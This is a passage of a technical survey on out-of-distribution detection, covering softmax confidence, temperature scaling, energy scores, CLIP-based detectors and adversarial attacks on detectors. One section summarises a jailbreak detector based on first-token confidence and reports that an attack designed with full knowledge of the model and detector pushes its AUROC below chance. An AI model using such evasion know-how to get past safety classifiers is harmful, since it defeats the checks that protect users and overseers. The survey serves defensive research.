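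De la Jara and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing seven detectors on 17 familiar datasets. They separate an image's level (how strongly it matches its best class name) from its sharpness (how far that match stands out from the rest). MCM measures only sharpness. This works well with 1,000 varied ImageNet classes, because a familiar image usually matches one name clearly better than the others. When the classes are 200 bird species, a familiar image matches many of the names, but its level is still much higher than that of a picture without a bird. On the bird dataset, MCM's FPR95 was 23%, compared with 2% for the largest similarity, which measures level.

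Changing the temperature can't fix this, because softmax discards the level. De la Jara and colleagues instead convert the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among familiar images and use the lowest of the three. This lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. Their measures of level and sharpness also use parts of the image, so some of the gain may come from that.

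Both scores fail when CLIP recognises the familiar classes poorly. De la Jara and colleagues found that MCM performed close to chance on satellite pictures and line drawings, because even familiar images don't clearly match any one class name. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was very poor at detecting new kinds of texture, and that a small network trained on textures did much better.

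### Sensitivity to temperature

Ming and colleagues tested the choice of temperature with 100 ImageNet classes and photographs of plants and animals. MCM at T = 1 had an FPR95 22.6 points lower than using the largest similarity as the score. T = 10 gave about the same result as T = 1, as expected, since both temperatures are close to the high-temperature limit.

*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* tests a wider range of temperatures, from 0.001 to 2, on five CLIP networks. Average detection improved as T rose and levelled off at about 0.1, ten times CLIP's own 0.01, and all five networks followed roughly this pattern. The score differs from plain MCM because its softmax includes extra texts, such as "an unrelated object", which take probability away from the familiar classes. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that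 the right temperature for MCM depends on the dataset. This dependence is more likely to matter below about 0.1 than above it.

Once T is on the plateau, its exact value matters less than the wording of the class descriptions. With the larger CLIP model, Ming and colleagues lowered FPR95 on ImageNet from 38.2% to 35.2% by averaging the text vectors of five phrasings, such as "a blurry photo of" and "a photo of many". This adds no computation when scoring an image, because a developer can compute the text vectors in advance.

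The value at which the plateau starts does not carry over to other models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Wireless Multimodal Foundation Models for 6G ISAC* (Farzanullah, Bin Sediq and colleagues, 2026) adapted MCM to a network that combines camera images with radio measurements from base stations. Radio signals have no natural verbal descriptions, so the paper replaced each class text with the average feature vector of one base station. The familiar data came from four stations along a simulated highway, and the unfamiliar data came from a simulated town.

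| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest similarity, no softmax | 0.875 | 55.8% |
| MCM, T = 0.1 | 0.830 | 61.2% |
| MCM, T = 10 | 0.882 | 46.1% |
| MCM, T above 50 | 0.882 | 46.0% |

A temperature of 0.1, where the CLIP results levelled off, gave the worst results of the eight values tested here, and they were worse than those without the softmax. The highest temperatures, including T = 100, gave the best results, but they improved FPR95 by only 0.1 points over T = 10. This is expected, since a temperature of 10 is already much larger than any gap between cosines.

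Farzanullah and colleagues emphasise that FPR95 fell by nearly ten points relative to the largest similarity. AUROC rose by only 0.007, so the benefit was concentrated near the strict threshold. The test has one familiar and one unfamiliar setting, both simulated, and concerns a change of surroundings more than new classes. Once T was high enough, the choice of inputs mattered far more than temperature. Radio measurements alone gave an AUROC of about 0.67, and images alone gave about 0.83.

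### Requests outside a dialogue system's scope

A voice assistant usually has a text classifier that sorts each request into an intent, such as setting an alarm or asking about the weather. The assistant should also notice when users ask for something it cannot do. For *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) paid people to write about 4,600 such requests after showing them examples of every supported intent. They also ran the more common test on a second dataset, SNIPS, removing some intents from training and treating them as unfamiliar.

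ODIN's small change to the input does not transfer directly to text, because words are discrete. Temperature scaling does transfer, and Gangal and colleagues used T = 1,000. The table gives AUROC for some of their scores, averaged over five runs.

| Score | Written out-of-scope requests | Held-out SNIPS intents |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, T = 1 | 70.8% | 93.5% |
| MSP, T = 1,000 | 76.9% | 94.3% |
| Closeness to the training class shares | 95.8% | 94.5% |
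| Local density of features, with a network trained for it | 95.6% | 90.4% |
| Sentence probability, generative classifier | 97.4% | 85.2% |
| Likelihood ratio, generative classifier | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Raising the temperature improved detection by six points on the written requests and by less than one on the held-out intents. Part of the larger gain may come from removing ties. At T = 1, the detector had to reject 100% of familiar requests in every run to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. This would happen if the top probability rounded to exactly 1 for more than 5% of the unfamiliar requests. At T = 1,000, the figure fell to 60.5%. On SNIPS, it rose from 16.7% to 31.3%, but varied widely between runs.

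The third row explains much of the MSP's weakness. This score flags a request whose class probabilities resemble the intents' shares of the training data. Comparing the probabilities with an even spread instead gave only 76.9%, the same as the high-temperature MSP. Some intents were much more common than others, so an unfamiliar request could receive a fairly high probability for a common intent. Kang and colleagues' account of networks drifting towards the class shares predicts this failure. Correcting for the shares gained 19 points, compared with six from temperature, and needs no unfamiliar examples.

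The last two scores come from a classifier that models how likely each sentence is under each intent. The likelihood ratio divides this probability by that of a background model, trained on sentences in which about half the words were replaced with random ones. This removes the effect of features that survive the replacement, such as common words. Another way of choosing the replacement words raised the AUROC on written requests to 98.2%, but on SNIPS it did no better than the MSP at T = 1,000. Gangal and colleagues used small recurrent networks, so the ranking of methods may not hold for today's language models.

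### Sampling temperature and scoring temperature

A generative language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling temperature divides these logits before the program draws the next token, so it affects the text. A high value makes unusual tokens more common, and a value near zero makes the program pick the most likely token almost every time. A scoring temperature divides the logits only to compute a confidence score, so it doesn't affect the text.

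Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives the letters A to D the logits 5, 3, 2 and 1. A softmax over these four gives A a probability of 83% at T = 1 and 58% at T = 2. A program with a sampling temperature of 2 would answer A 58% of the time, while one that used 2 only as a scoring temperature could answer A every time and report a confidence of 58%.

Used this way, the model is a four-class classifier, and its top probability can predict whether the answer is correct. A scoring temperature affects its calibration and how it ranks its answers by confidence, as it does for an image classifier.

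As with images, a score that predicts correctness well may not detect unfamiliar inputs. A softmax over the four letters also leaves out every other token, so A can get 83% even if the model gave nearly all its probability to those other tokens.

### The probability of generated text

For longer answers, a natural score is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If every token had a probability of 50%, the perplexity would be 2. Low perplexity means that the model assigned high probabilities to the tokens it generated, so perplexity could help detect unfamiliar inputs if they lead to less predictable text.

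Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AP-OOD* with a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. The table gives AUROC for recognising four other kinds of input from the model's summaries. Their own method compares the tokens' internal vectors with those typical of the training data and learns which tokens to give more weight.

| Unfamiliar input | Perplexity | Entropy | AP-OOD |
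|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 41.7% | 59.8% | 93.5% |
| Articles from many newspapers | 52.9% | 76.9% | 94.4% |
| Reddit posts | 82.6% | 93.4% | 98.7% |
| Chat conversations | 77.9% | 87.1% | 98.9% |
| Average | 63.8% | 79.3% | 96.4% |

For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity was worse than chance because the model's summaries of unfamiliar articles tended to be more predictable than its summaries of familiar ones. Hofmann and colleagues cite an example from earlier work that suggests why. A model trained on BBC articles often responds to a CNN article with "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like this is useless as a summary but very predictable after the first few words. A good summary of a familiar article can have high perplexity because there are many ways to word it.

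Changing the scoring temperature is unlikely to fix this. If the model's preferred token leads every alternative by a wider margin throughout the stock phrase than in the genuine summary, the phrase scores higher at any temperature. A higher sampling temperature also raises the perplexity of the text, even when the input is familiar, because the model draws less likely tokens more often.

Internal vectors are no guarantee of success either. On English-to-French translation, AP-OOD lowered the best previous FPR95 only from 77.1% to 70.4%.

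### Flagging hostile prompts by the first token

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use a scoring temperature for a related purpose, to flag prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They observed that models are often less confident about the first token of their reply to these prompts than to ordinary ones. Their detector adds a short, harmless instruction before the prompt, divides the first token's logits by a temperature, and flags the prompt if the highest probability is below a threshold. It adds almost no computation because it uses the same run of the model that produces the reply.

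They tested the two parts separately. The table gives AUROC for one family of attacks on three models with about seven billion parameters each.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 87.4% | 16.2% | 65.9% |
| With temperature | 88.7% | 17.1% | 70.8% |
| With the added instruction | 94.4% | 78.6% | 84.5% |
| With both | 95.8% | 79.6% | 89.5% |

The added instruction accounts for most of the improvement. On Vicuna, the first-token confidence was usually higher for hostile prompts than for ordinary ones, and temperature alone barely changed this. Chen and colleagues chose the temperature by searching from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01 on training data, so using the method requires some knowledge of what hostile prompts look like. They explain the gain with an argument for temperatures above 1, but in their search the temperature had a substantial effect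 around 0.5.

Unlike most unfamiliar inputs, hostile prompts can also be adapted to the detector. When Chen and colleagues designed an attack with full knowledge of both Vicuna and the detector, AUROC fell to 47.6%, slightly below chance. The detector still reached about 89% or 90% against similar attacks designed on other models and then tried on Vicuna.

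## Why uncertainty about the label is not unfamiliarity

The MSP measures how clearly one known class fits an input better than the other known classes. OOD detection requires knowing whether the input came from the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these are different quantities and that no change to the scoring rule can turn one into the other. Temperature scaling is such a change, so if they are right, it cannot make the MSP measure whether an input came from the training distribution.

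Their example is a classifier that learns only to tell cars from trucks. Training rewards features that differ between the two, but not features that would set a dog apart from both. If a dog happens to have some of the features typical of trucks, the classifier may label it "truck" with high confidence. Li and colleagues trained a small network on the automobiles and trucks of CIFAR-10 and ran it on pictures of dogs. Its confidence on the dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. (With only two classes, no temperature could have reordered the images anyway.)

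*Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) describes what softmax confidence is missing as the probability of an extra "none of these" class. This class should get most of the probability when an input is unfamiliar, but its probability is hard to estimate because the training data contain few or no such inputs.

The mismatch causes errors in both directions. Familiar inputs can have a low MSP, and unfamiliar ones a high MSP.

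### Familiar images with several right answers

ImageNet assigns one label to each image, but many images show more than one thing, such as a desk with a monitor on it. A good classifier should divide its probability between the two labels, which lowers the MSP. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images and ran five networks on them, from a small ResNet to a very large vision transformer. The networks were much less certain about these images than about other ImageNet images. The AUROC for distinguishing them from images of new classes was only about 60%.

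The new classes came from ImageNet-OOD, a test set that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built to isolate semantic shift. They took its images from the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong to, so that the familiar and unfamiliar images look alike in style. They removed every class that contains a familiar class or is contained in one. They also removed all living things, because their categories overlap in untidy ways. Then they spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand to avoid near-identical pairs such as violins and violas. The final test set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

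Ambiguity explains only part of the 60%, since ImageNet-OOD images are hard to detect even when all of ImageNet's test images count as familiar. At the threshold that accepts 95% of those test images, a ResNet-50's MSP also accepts 77.4% of the new-class images.

A higher temperature can in principle reduce this problem. An image with two valid labels has one small logit gap and many large ones, like input A in the earlier worked example, and raising T reduces the weight of the small gap. But Li and colleagues report the 60% for logit-based scores as a group, not just for the MSP at T = 1, so the gain on these images is probably small.

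### Unfamiliar images with one confident answer

Li and colleagues give an example of the opposite failure, the "striped" class in a collection of texture photographs. Every logit-based score they tried did about as well as chance on this class. Perhaps stripes are such good evidence for "zebra" among ImageNet's classes that the network needs little else to be confident. They picked this class because the scores fail on it, so it shows that the failure exists but not how common it is.

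Their broader test covers 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD sets: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of plants and animals. FPR95 averaged 66.5% for the MSP and more than 60% for the other logit-based scores. These rates are poor, but the scores can still be useful. An uninformative score would have an FPR95 of 95%, and the small example at the start had an AUROC of 83% despite an FPR95 of 60%.

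The failure also occurs with text. BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, was 96.3% accurate on familiar test data. Li and colleagues ran it on SNLI, which contains sentences about image captions, and on QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. For SNLI, the MSP had an FPR95 of 95.6%, no better than guessing. For QNLI, the FPR95 is above 92% in the paper's text, but its table has 82.6% for the MSP and 88.4% for the maximum logit.

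Changing the temperature can separate a confidently misclassified new object from a familiar one only if the gaps between their logits follow different patterns, and the temperature that works may be a low one. For the striped textures, the MSP and the maximum logit both performed near chance. The maximum logit usually ranks inputs much as a very high temperature does, so raising T is unlikely to help there.

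### How much information is missing

Sometimes the network has not learned features that distinguish a new class from the classes it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, and its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A distance-based detector that used the features directly reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. The logits are computed from these same features, so temperature scaling can't recover information the features lack.

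To estimate this loss on ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from OOD features, using labelled examples of both. Even with features from the largest vision transformer, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below 100%. They call this error irreducible for any detector that uses these features. But the experiment shows a limit only for linear detectors, and a more flexible classifier might separate the two groups better.

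Much of the remaining error had a different cause. The features contained useful differences, but a detector without OOD examples could not identify them, and they varied between OOD sets. Balachandran discusses the argument directly, calls it complementary and reports a similar gap. In 19 tests free of the leak described earlier, a linear classifier with labelled OOD examples had an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted only to familiar data closed the gap. The features therefore contain some of the information, but choosing one number to divide the logits by is a very limited way to extract it.

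### The overall level of the logits

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. For example, an input with logits (10, 2, 2) and one with logits (3, −5, −5) have the same MSP at every temperature, because the top logit exceeds each of the others by 8 in both cases. This holds even if the second input is a new object that fits no class well.

Both the maximum logit and the energy score keep the level. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, combines all the logits:

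E(x; T) = T ln Σ_i exp(z_i / T)

(Liu and colleagues define energy as minus this quantity. With the sign used here, higher means more familiar.) The sum is the denominator of the softmax, so taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

T ln MSP = max_i z_i − E

E = max_i z_i − T ln MSP

Because ln MSP is never positive, the energy score is at least the maximum logit. It exceeds the maximum logit by at most T ln K.

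| Logits | MSP, T = 1 | Maximum logit | Energy score, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2) | 99.93% | 10 | 10.0007 |
| (3, −5, −5) | 99.93% | 3 | 3.0007 |
| (10, 10, 2) | 49.99% | 10 | 10.69 |

The third row could be an image with two valid labels. The second label makes its MSP low, leaves its maximum logit unchanged, and raises its energy score.

Temperature never changes the ranking by maximum logit, but it does affect the energy score. As T approaches zero, the energy score approaches the maximum logit. As T grows, it approaches the average logit plus T ln K, where T ln K is the same for every input. At very high temperatures, the energy score therefore ranks inputs by their average logit, while the MSP ranks them by the difference between their largest logit and that average.

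Liu and colleagues argue that the subtraction in the first formula makes the MSP a biased score. Familiar inputs tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher energy score, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image has an MSP of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, while an image of a house number has an MSP of 0.99 and an energy score of 7.11. The MSP still ranks this pair correctly, and detection depends on order, so the example is weaker evidence against the MSP than the scores suggest.

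### How much the level matters in practice

The training loss doesn't determine the level of the logits, since adding the same number to all of them changes no probability. For one training example with features h, the gradient of the loss with respect to class i's weight vector is

(p_i − y_i) h

where y_i is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The p_i and the y_i each sum to one, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors, and weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights a little at each step, pulls the sum towards zero. Once it is there, the average logit is the same for every input, apart from small constant terms.

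In such a network, the pair (10, 2, 2) and (3, −5, −5) could not occur, because their averages differ (4.67 and −2.33). The maximum logit would rank inputs exactly as the mean logit gap does, and a high temperature would reproduce that ranking. Real networks only approximate this, but the OpenOOD results are consistent with it. On ImageNet's far-OOD images, the maximum logit and LogitGap, which ignores the overall level of the logits, had almost the same AUROC, more than four points above the MSP's. Most of the maximum logit's advantage over the MSP there seems to come from how it weights the gaps, and temperature can change that weighting.

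CLIP is different because its logits are similarities to texts, and their overall level can vary freely. Softmax discards this level, which can matter a great deal, as it did on the bird dataset.

### When the maximum logit and energy score win

Liu and colleagues report that the energy score lowered average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0% on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two sets, from 88.5% to 85.2% on textures and from 91.9% to 91.0% on house numbers. The largest proportional drop in FPR95, from 30.8% to 8.3%, was on cropped scene photographs. The gain was concentrated near the threshold used for FPR95 and depended heavily on the OOD set.

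The case for the maximum logit is strongest when many classes are similar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that a network with many fine-grained classes often spreads its probability over several of them. A familiar dog may get a low MSP only because its breed is hard to determine.

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives a familiar dog a logit of 12 for each of four breeds and 0 for every other class. It gives an unfamiliar object a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the rest. At T = 1, the dog's MSP is 25.0% and the object's is 74.9%, so the MSP wrongly ranks the object as more familiar. The maximum logits, 12 and 8, rank the two correctly. Raising the temperature to T = 2 also corrects the ranking, with MSPs of 15.5% for the dog and 5.2% for the object.

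Hendrycks and colleagues tested the idea with ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of images of 365 kinds of scene. The table gives AUROC.

| Trained on | OOD images | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Textures | 80% | 87% |
| ImageNet | Scenes from Places365 | 79% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Scenes from LSUN | 75% | 77% |
| Places365 | Computer-generated blobs | 72% | 98% |
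| Places365 | Textures | 65% | 79% |
| Places365 | New kinds of scene | 61% | 64% |

With ten classes the advantage almost vanished: on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 90.08% for the MSP and 90.22% for the maximum logit. On Places365 it rose from 76.0% to 85.8%, but about half of that gain came from the blobs. For new kinds of scene, the only near-OOD test in the table, the maximum logit gained three points of AUROC while its FPR95 was one point worse. (The paper also lists an FPR95 of 4% and an AUROC of 79% for the maximum logit on one type of noise. Both can't be right, since the first figure implies an AUROC of at least 91%.)

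The maximum logit has another advantage for networks that assign several labels to one image. These networks compute an independent probability for each label instead of using a softmax. Applying a softmax to such a network cut AUROC by 19.6% on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

Later results are mixed. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, tested a CIFAR-100 network on five OOD sets. The maximum logit beat the MSP by 5 to 8 points of AUROC on all of them, and the energy score did slightly better still. On ImageNet, they used a combined measure of wrong labels and accepted OOD images, and the MSP beat the maximum logit on five of eight OOD sets, though mostly by very little. The MSP's advantage was larger on food pictures in a test with 200 ImageNet classes, where the combined error was 0.181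 for the MSP and 0.218 for the maximum logit.

### The optimal test

If the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs were known, the best way to tell them apart would follow from a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Compute the ratio

g(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

where p_in and p_out are the densities of the input under the two distributions, and reject the inputs with the highest ratios. For any given share of familiar inputs rejected, no other rule catches more OOD inputs.

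A user who also wants to avoid wrong labels needs a second term. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, assign a cost to each kind of mistake and derive the rule with the lowest expected cost. If a wrong label on a familiar input costs 1, the rule rejects x when

r(x) + c g(x) > cost of rejecting a familiar input

Here r(x) is the probability that the best label is wrong, assuming x is familiar. The constant c equals (loss from accepting an OOD input − loss from rejecting it) × π/(1 − π), where π is the share of OOD inputs.

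For example, suppose the loss is 0.2 for rejecting a familiar input, 1 for accepting an OOD input, and 0 for rejecting an OOD input. If 10% of inputs are OOD, then c = 1/9.

| Input | Top class probability | g(x) | r(x) + c g(x) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear familiar photograph | 99% | 0.1 | 0.02 | accept |
| Ambiguous familiar photograph | 60% | 0.1 | 0.41 | reject |
| New object, confident label | 99% | 9 | 1.01 | reject |

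The MSP contains only r(x), so it gives the first and third inputs the same score. It matches the optimal rule when c is zero, meaning OOD inputs never arrive or accepting them causes no more loss than rejecting them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the remaining rule, to abstain when the expected loss exceeds the loss from rejecting, to Chow in 1970. This rule also requires the right class probabilities. If a network's logits are correct up to a common scale, the right temperature makes the MSP optimal for this purpose.

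For pure OOD detection, only g(x) matters. The MSP then gives the optimal order only if g always falls as the MSP rises, and nothing in classifier training ensures this. The condition would hold if, for example, unfamiliar inputs differed from familiar ones only in that ambiguous cases were more common.

Narasimhan and colleagues show that maximum softmax probability (MSP) can rank inputs badly even when the unfamiliar ones come from a single extra class of the same kind as the others. Let u be the true probability that an input belongs to this unknown class. Because the classifier was trained without that class, its probabilities for the known classes are the true ones divided by 1 − u, which makes them sum to one. Suppose one input has true probabilities of 45% and 5% for two known classes and 50% for the unknown class, while another has 60%, 40% and 0%. The first has an MSP of 90% and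 the second 60%, so the detector rejects the second input first, although it is certain to belong to a known class.

In the extreme case, all known classes have equal probabilities. With nine of them, the MSP is always 11.1%, whether u is 1% or 99%. Temperature can't help, because it only rescales differences between known classes, and u has already dropped out of the calculation. Scores that keep the level of the logits can fail too. In a simulation with four round clusters of points, one left out of training, both the MSP and the maximum logit tended to be higher for the unseen cluster than for the familiar ones.

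The paper adds that the optimal rule rejects inputs when the MSP is above a threshold, the opposite of normal practice. But that threshold is different for each input and depends on u, so it doesn't follow that a high MSP is generally a sign of unfamiliarity.

### Why the optimal test is hard to use

Modelling the familiar data alone is not enough, because the ratio also depends on p_out, and a developer usually doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Liu and colleagues recommend the energy score partly because it is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs", but even the exact density would be the wrong score in some cases. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one of the same width centred on 2. An input at 1 is equally likely under both curves, while an input at −2 is about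 400 times as likely under the familiar curve as under the unfamiliar one. A detector based on familiar density would still reject −2 before 1, because −2 is further from 0.

Narasimhan and colleagues tried to approximate the optimal rule by adding a feature-based score to the MSP as a stand-in for the ratio. On ImageNet, one version had a lower combined error than the MSP on five of eight OOD sets and a higher one on the other three. They acknowledge that the method is limited by how well it estimates the ratio.

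A developer could also train an extra "anything else" class on example outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Choosing a temperature with example outliers has the same weakness, although a single number can't be fitted to them as closely as a whole class can.

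### Why better classifiers still tend to detect better

None of this makes the MSP a bad choice compared with its rivals. Li and colleagues describe it as "still highly competitive", and their argument also applies to the maximum logit, the energy score and distance-based scores.

The link between accuracy and detection is another reason not to dismiss the MSP. Within the ResNet family, Vaze and colleagues found that the two had a correlation of 0.99 for similar new classes and 1.00 for dissimilar ones, higher than the correlations described earlier across many kinds of network. They also improved the simple approach on small benchmarks by training longer, varying the image alterations more and smoothing the labels. With these changes and the maximum logit as the score, an ordinary classifier had the best published results on four of six benchmarks.

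The link between accuracy and the MSP's AUROC weakens for the best networks. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet models and found a nearly linear relationship up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, models with similar accuracy differed more in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, depending on their pretraining data. AUROC rose sharply for models pretrained on the larger collection from which the test's "new" classes come. Their pretraining had already included such objects, so their results are weaker evidence of how they would handle objects that are new to them.

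### Errors or origin

A user may not care where an input came from as long as the answer is right. A low score for an ambiguous familiar image is useful to them because the label may well be wrong. SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so accepting its sentence pairs does no harm when BART classifies them correctly. This user would therefore want half of the behaviour that Li and colleagues count as failure.

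Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors on 13 network architectures. The newer detectors improved very little on the MSP at finding new classes in ImageNet-OOD, and none beat it at catching the classifier's errors. Their gains on earlier benchmarks came from giving higher scores to familiar images that the classifier had mislabelled, not from catching more OOD images. This raises AUROC when the benchmark treats every familiar image as one to accept, but the detector also accepts more wrong labels.

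The newer detectors were also more sensitive than the MSP to changes that don't affect the label. In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the predicted class but lowered the image's rank by 38% under one of these detectors and 40% under another.

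## Inputs far from the training data and inputs made to deceive

The failures described so far came mostly from ordinary images and texts. The score can also fail almost completely on inputs with extremely large values and on inputs that someone has deliberately altered.

### Confidence along a ray

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of network gives some class a softmax confidence close to 1 if its input is moved far enough in nearly any direction. The theorem covers networks made of linear layers, pooling and ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Many convolutional networks, including the usual ResNets, are of this type.

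The proof takes an input x, multiplies it by a growing number α, and follows the logits.

1. As long as the same ReLU units stay active, the whole network computes a linear function plus a constant. The number of units is finite, so the input space divides into finitely many regions with one such function each.
2. Each region is convex, so a straight ray that leaves a region can't return to it. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
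3. In that last region, the logit of class i is α(v_i · x) + a_i, where v_i and a_i are fixed. Every logit therefore changes at a constant rate as α grows.
4. Unless two classes have identical v_i, one class has the highest rate for almost every direction x. Its gap to every other class grows without limit.
5. The sum R of the terms exp(−g_j/T) then approaches zero, and the top probability approaches 1.

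A small network shows the effect. It takes a single number t, and its two hidden units compute h_1 = max(0, t) and h_2 = max(0, 4 − t). The logits are h_1 for "cat", h_1/2 + h_2 for "dog" and a constant 1 for "horse". At t = 4 they are 4, 2 and 1, as in the first example. Beyond t = 4 the second unit stays at zero, so the "cat" logit exceeds the "dog" logit by t/2 and the "horse" logit by t − 1.

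| | t = 4 | t = 40 | t = 400 | t = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit gap | 2.5 | 29.5 | 299.5 | 2,999.5 |
| MSP, T = 1 | 84.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MSP, T = 10 | 39.1% | 86.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MSP, T = 1,000 | 33.4% | 34.0% | 40.2% | 86.7% |

### Why no temperature prevents it

Dividing the logits by T produces another ReLU network, so the theorem applies to it as well. A higher temperature only delays the rise in confidence. In the table, when T is ten times as high, t has to be roughly ten times as large to reach the same confidence.

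No temperature puts the inputs in the right order for detection. Far enough along the ray, even an input's smallest logit gap exceeds the largest gap of any familiar test image. As shown earlier, this means the input scores at least as high as those images at every T. The mean logit gap, which is the high-temperature limit, also grows, so the farthest inputs look the most familiar. The maximum logit usually fails too, because it has to rise as the gaps widen if the average logit stays roughly constant.

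Hein and colleagues also conclude that temperature scaling cannot detect these inputs, and note that ODIN's change to the image moves it towards even higher confidence. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is nearly zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

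Newer architectures may limit the growth. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, rescales the values in a layer to a fixed average and spread, so doubling an already large input hardly changes them. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such layer keeps a network's expected output bounded however far the input moves. The proof covers infinitely wide networks that predict a number, but small networks behaved the same way on three simple curves. Bounded logits can still produce high confidence. With two classes, a gap of 10 between the logits gives a probability of 99.995%.

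### Images cannot go to infinity

Pixel values have a limited range, usually 0 to 1, so no real image lies far along a ray. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. To test the effect on images, they multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers.

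Most of the values in these enlarged images are invalid, so the researchers also clipped every value to the valid range. At a factor of 8.1, this leaves about 88% of the values at exactly 1. On all four datasets, the networks gave at least 98.7% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%, which shows that valid pixel values don't prevent high confidence. Many familiar images score that high too, so these counts don't measure how well a detector would rank the two groups.

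Less extreme noise is easier to detect, though not reliably. With smoothed noise as the outliers, the MSP had an AUROC of 99.8% for the digit network, 82.7% for CIFAR-10 and 67.2% for CIFAR-100. The Gaussian noise in ODIN's tests was also within the valid input range, because Liang and colleagues clipped it to between 0 and 1. Those tests therefore provide little evidence about inputs outside that range.

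Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, built 17 sets of synthetic images to test ImageNet detectors, and counted a test as failed if a detector accepted more than 10% of a set. On the three networks for which they give details, the MSP accepted no black, white, grey or single-colour images, which a faulty or covered camera might produce. On one convolutional network, however, it accepted 60.5% of the images with another synthetic pattern. Feature-based detectors, which often do better on photographs, accepted every black, white and grey image on that network.

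The theorem also doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues' finding that predictions drift towards a constant, low-confidence prediction. Their mathematical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1, and their experiments used noise, rotation and changes of style. The signal from a strange image of ordinary brightness can shrink as it passes through the network, even though multiplying the image by a large enough number would make the signal grow.

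The theorem matters most where inputs have no natural limits, such as raw measurements from a sensor. Checking that every value lies within the range seen in training would catch the most extreme cases before they reach the classifier, and takes almost no computation.

### Small deliberate changes

Someone who wants to mislead a detector can stay well inside the valid range. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and the score responds slightly to each of them. Many tiny changes pushing the score the same way can add up to a large effect, even if nobody can see the difference. They can raise the score of an OOD image so the detector accepts it, or lower the score of an in-distribution image so the detector rejects it.

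Large pretrained networks are vulnerable too. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) used a large vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, and changed each value in 128 CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255, a single brightness step. The AUROC fell from 94.3% to 27.5% for the MSP, from 98.0% to 41.3% for the Mahalanobis distance, and from 94.7% to below 10% for a detector based on CLIP. It fell least, from 97.1% to 71.8%, for a variant of the Mahalanobis distance that subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole.

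*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tested both directions on CIFAR-10 networks, with changes of up to 2/255 and 8/255. The table gives AUROC averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. PRO, a recent detector, alters each image to lower its score, the reverse of ODIN's step. It is combined here with a score that estimates the distance to the decision boundaries.

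| Detector | OOD scores raised, 2/255 | OOD scores raised, 8/255 | Familiar scores lowered, 2/255 | Familiar scores lowered, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
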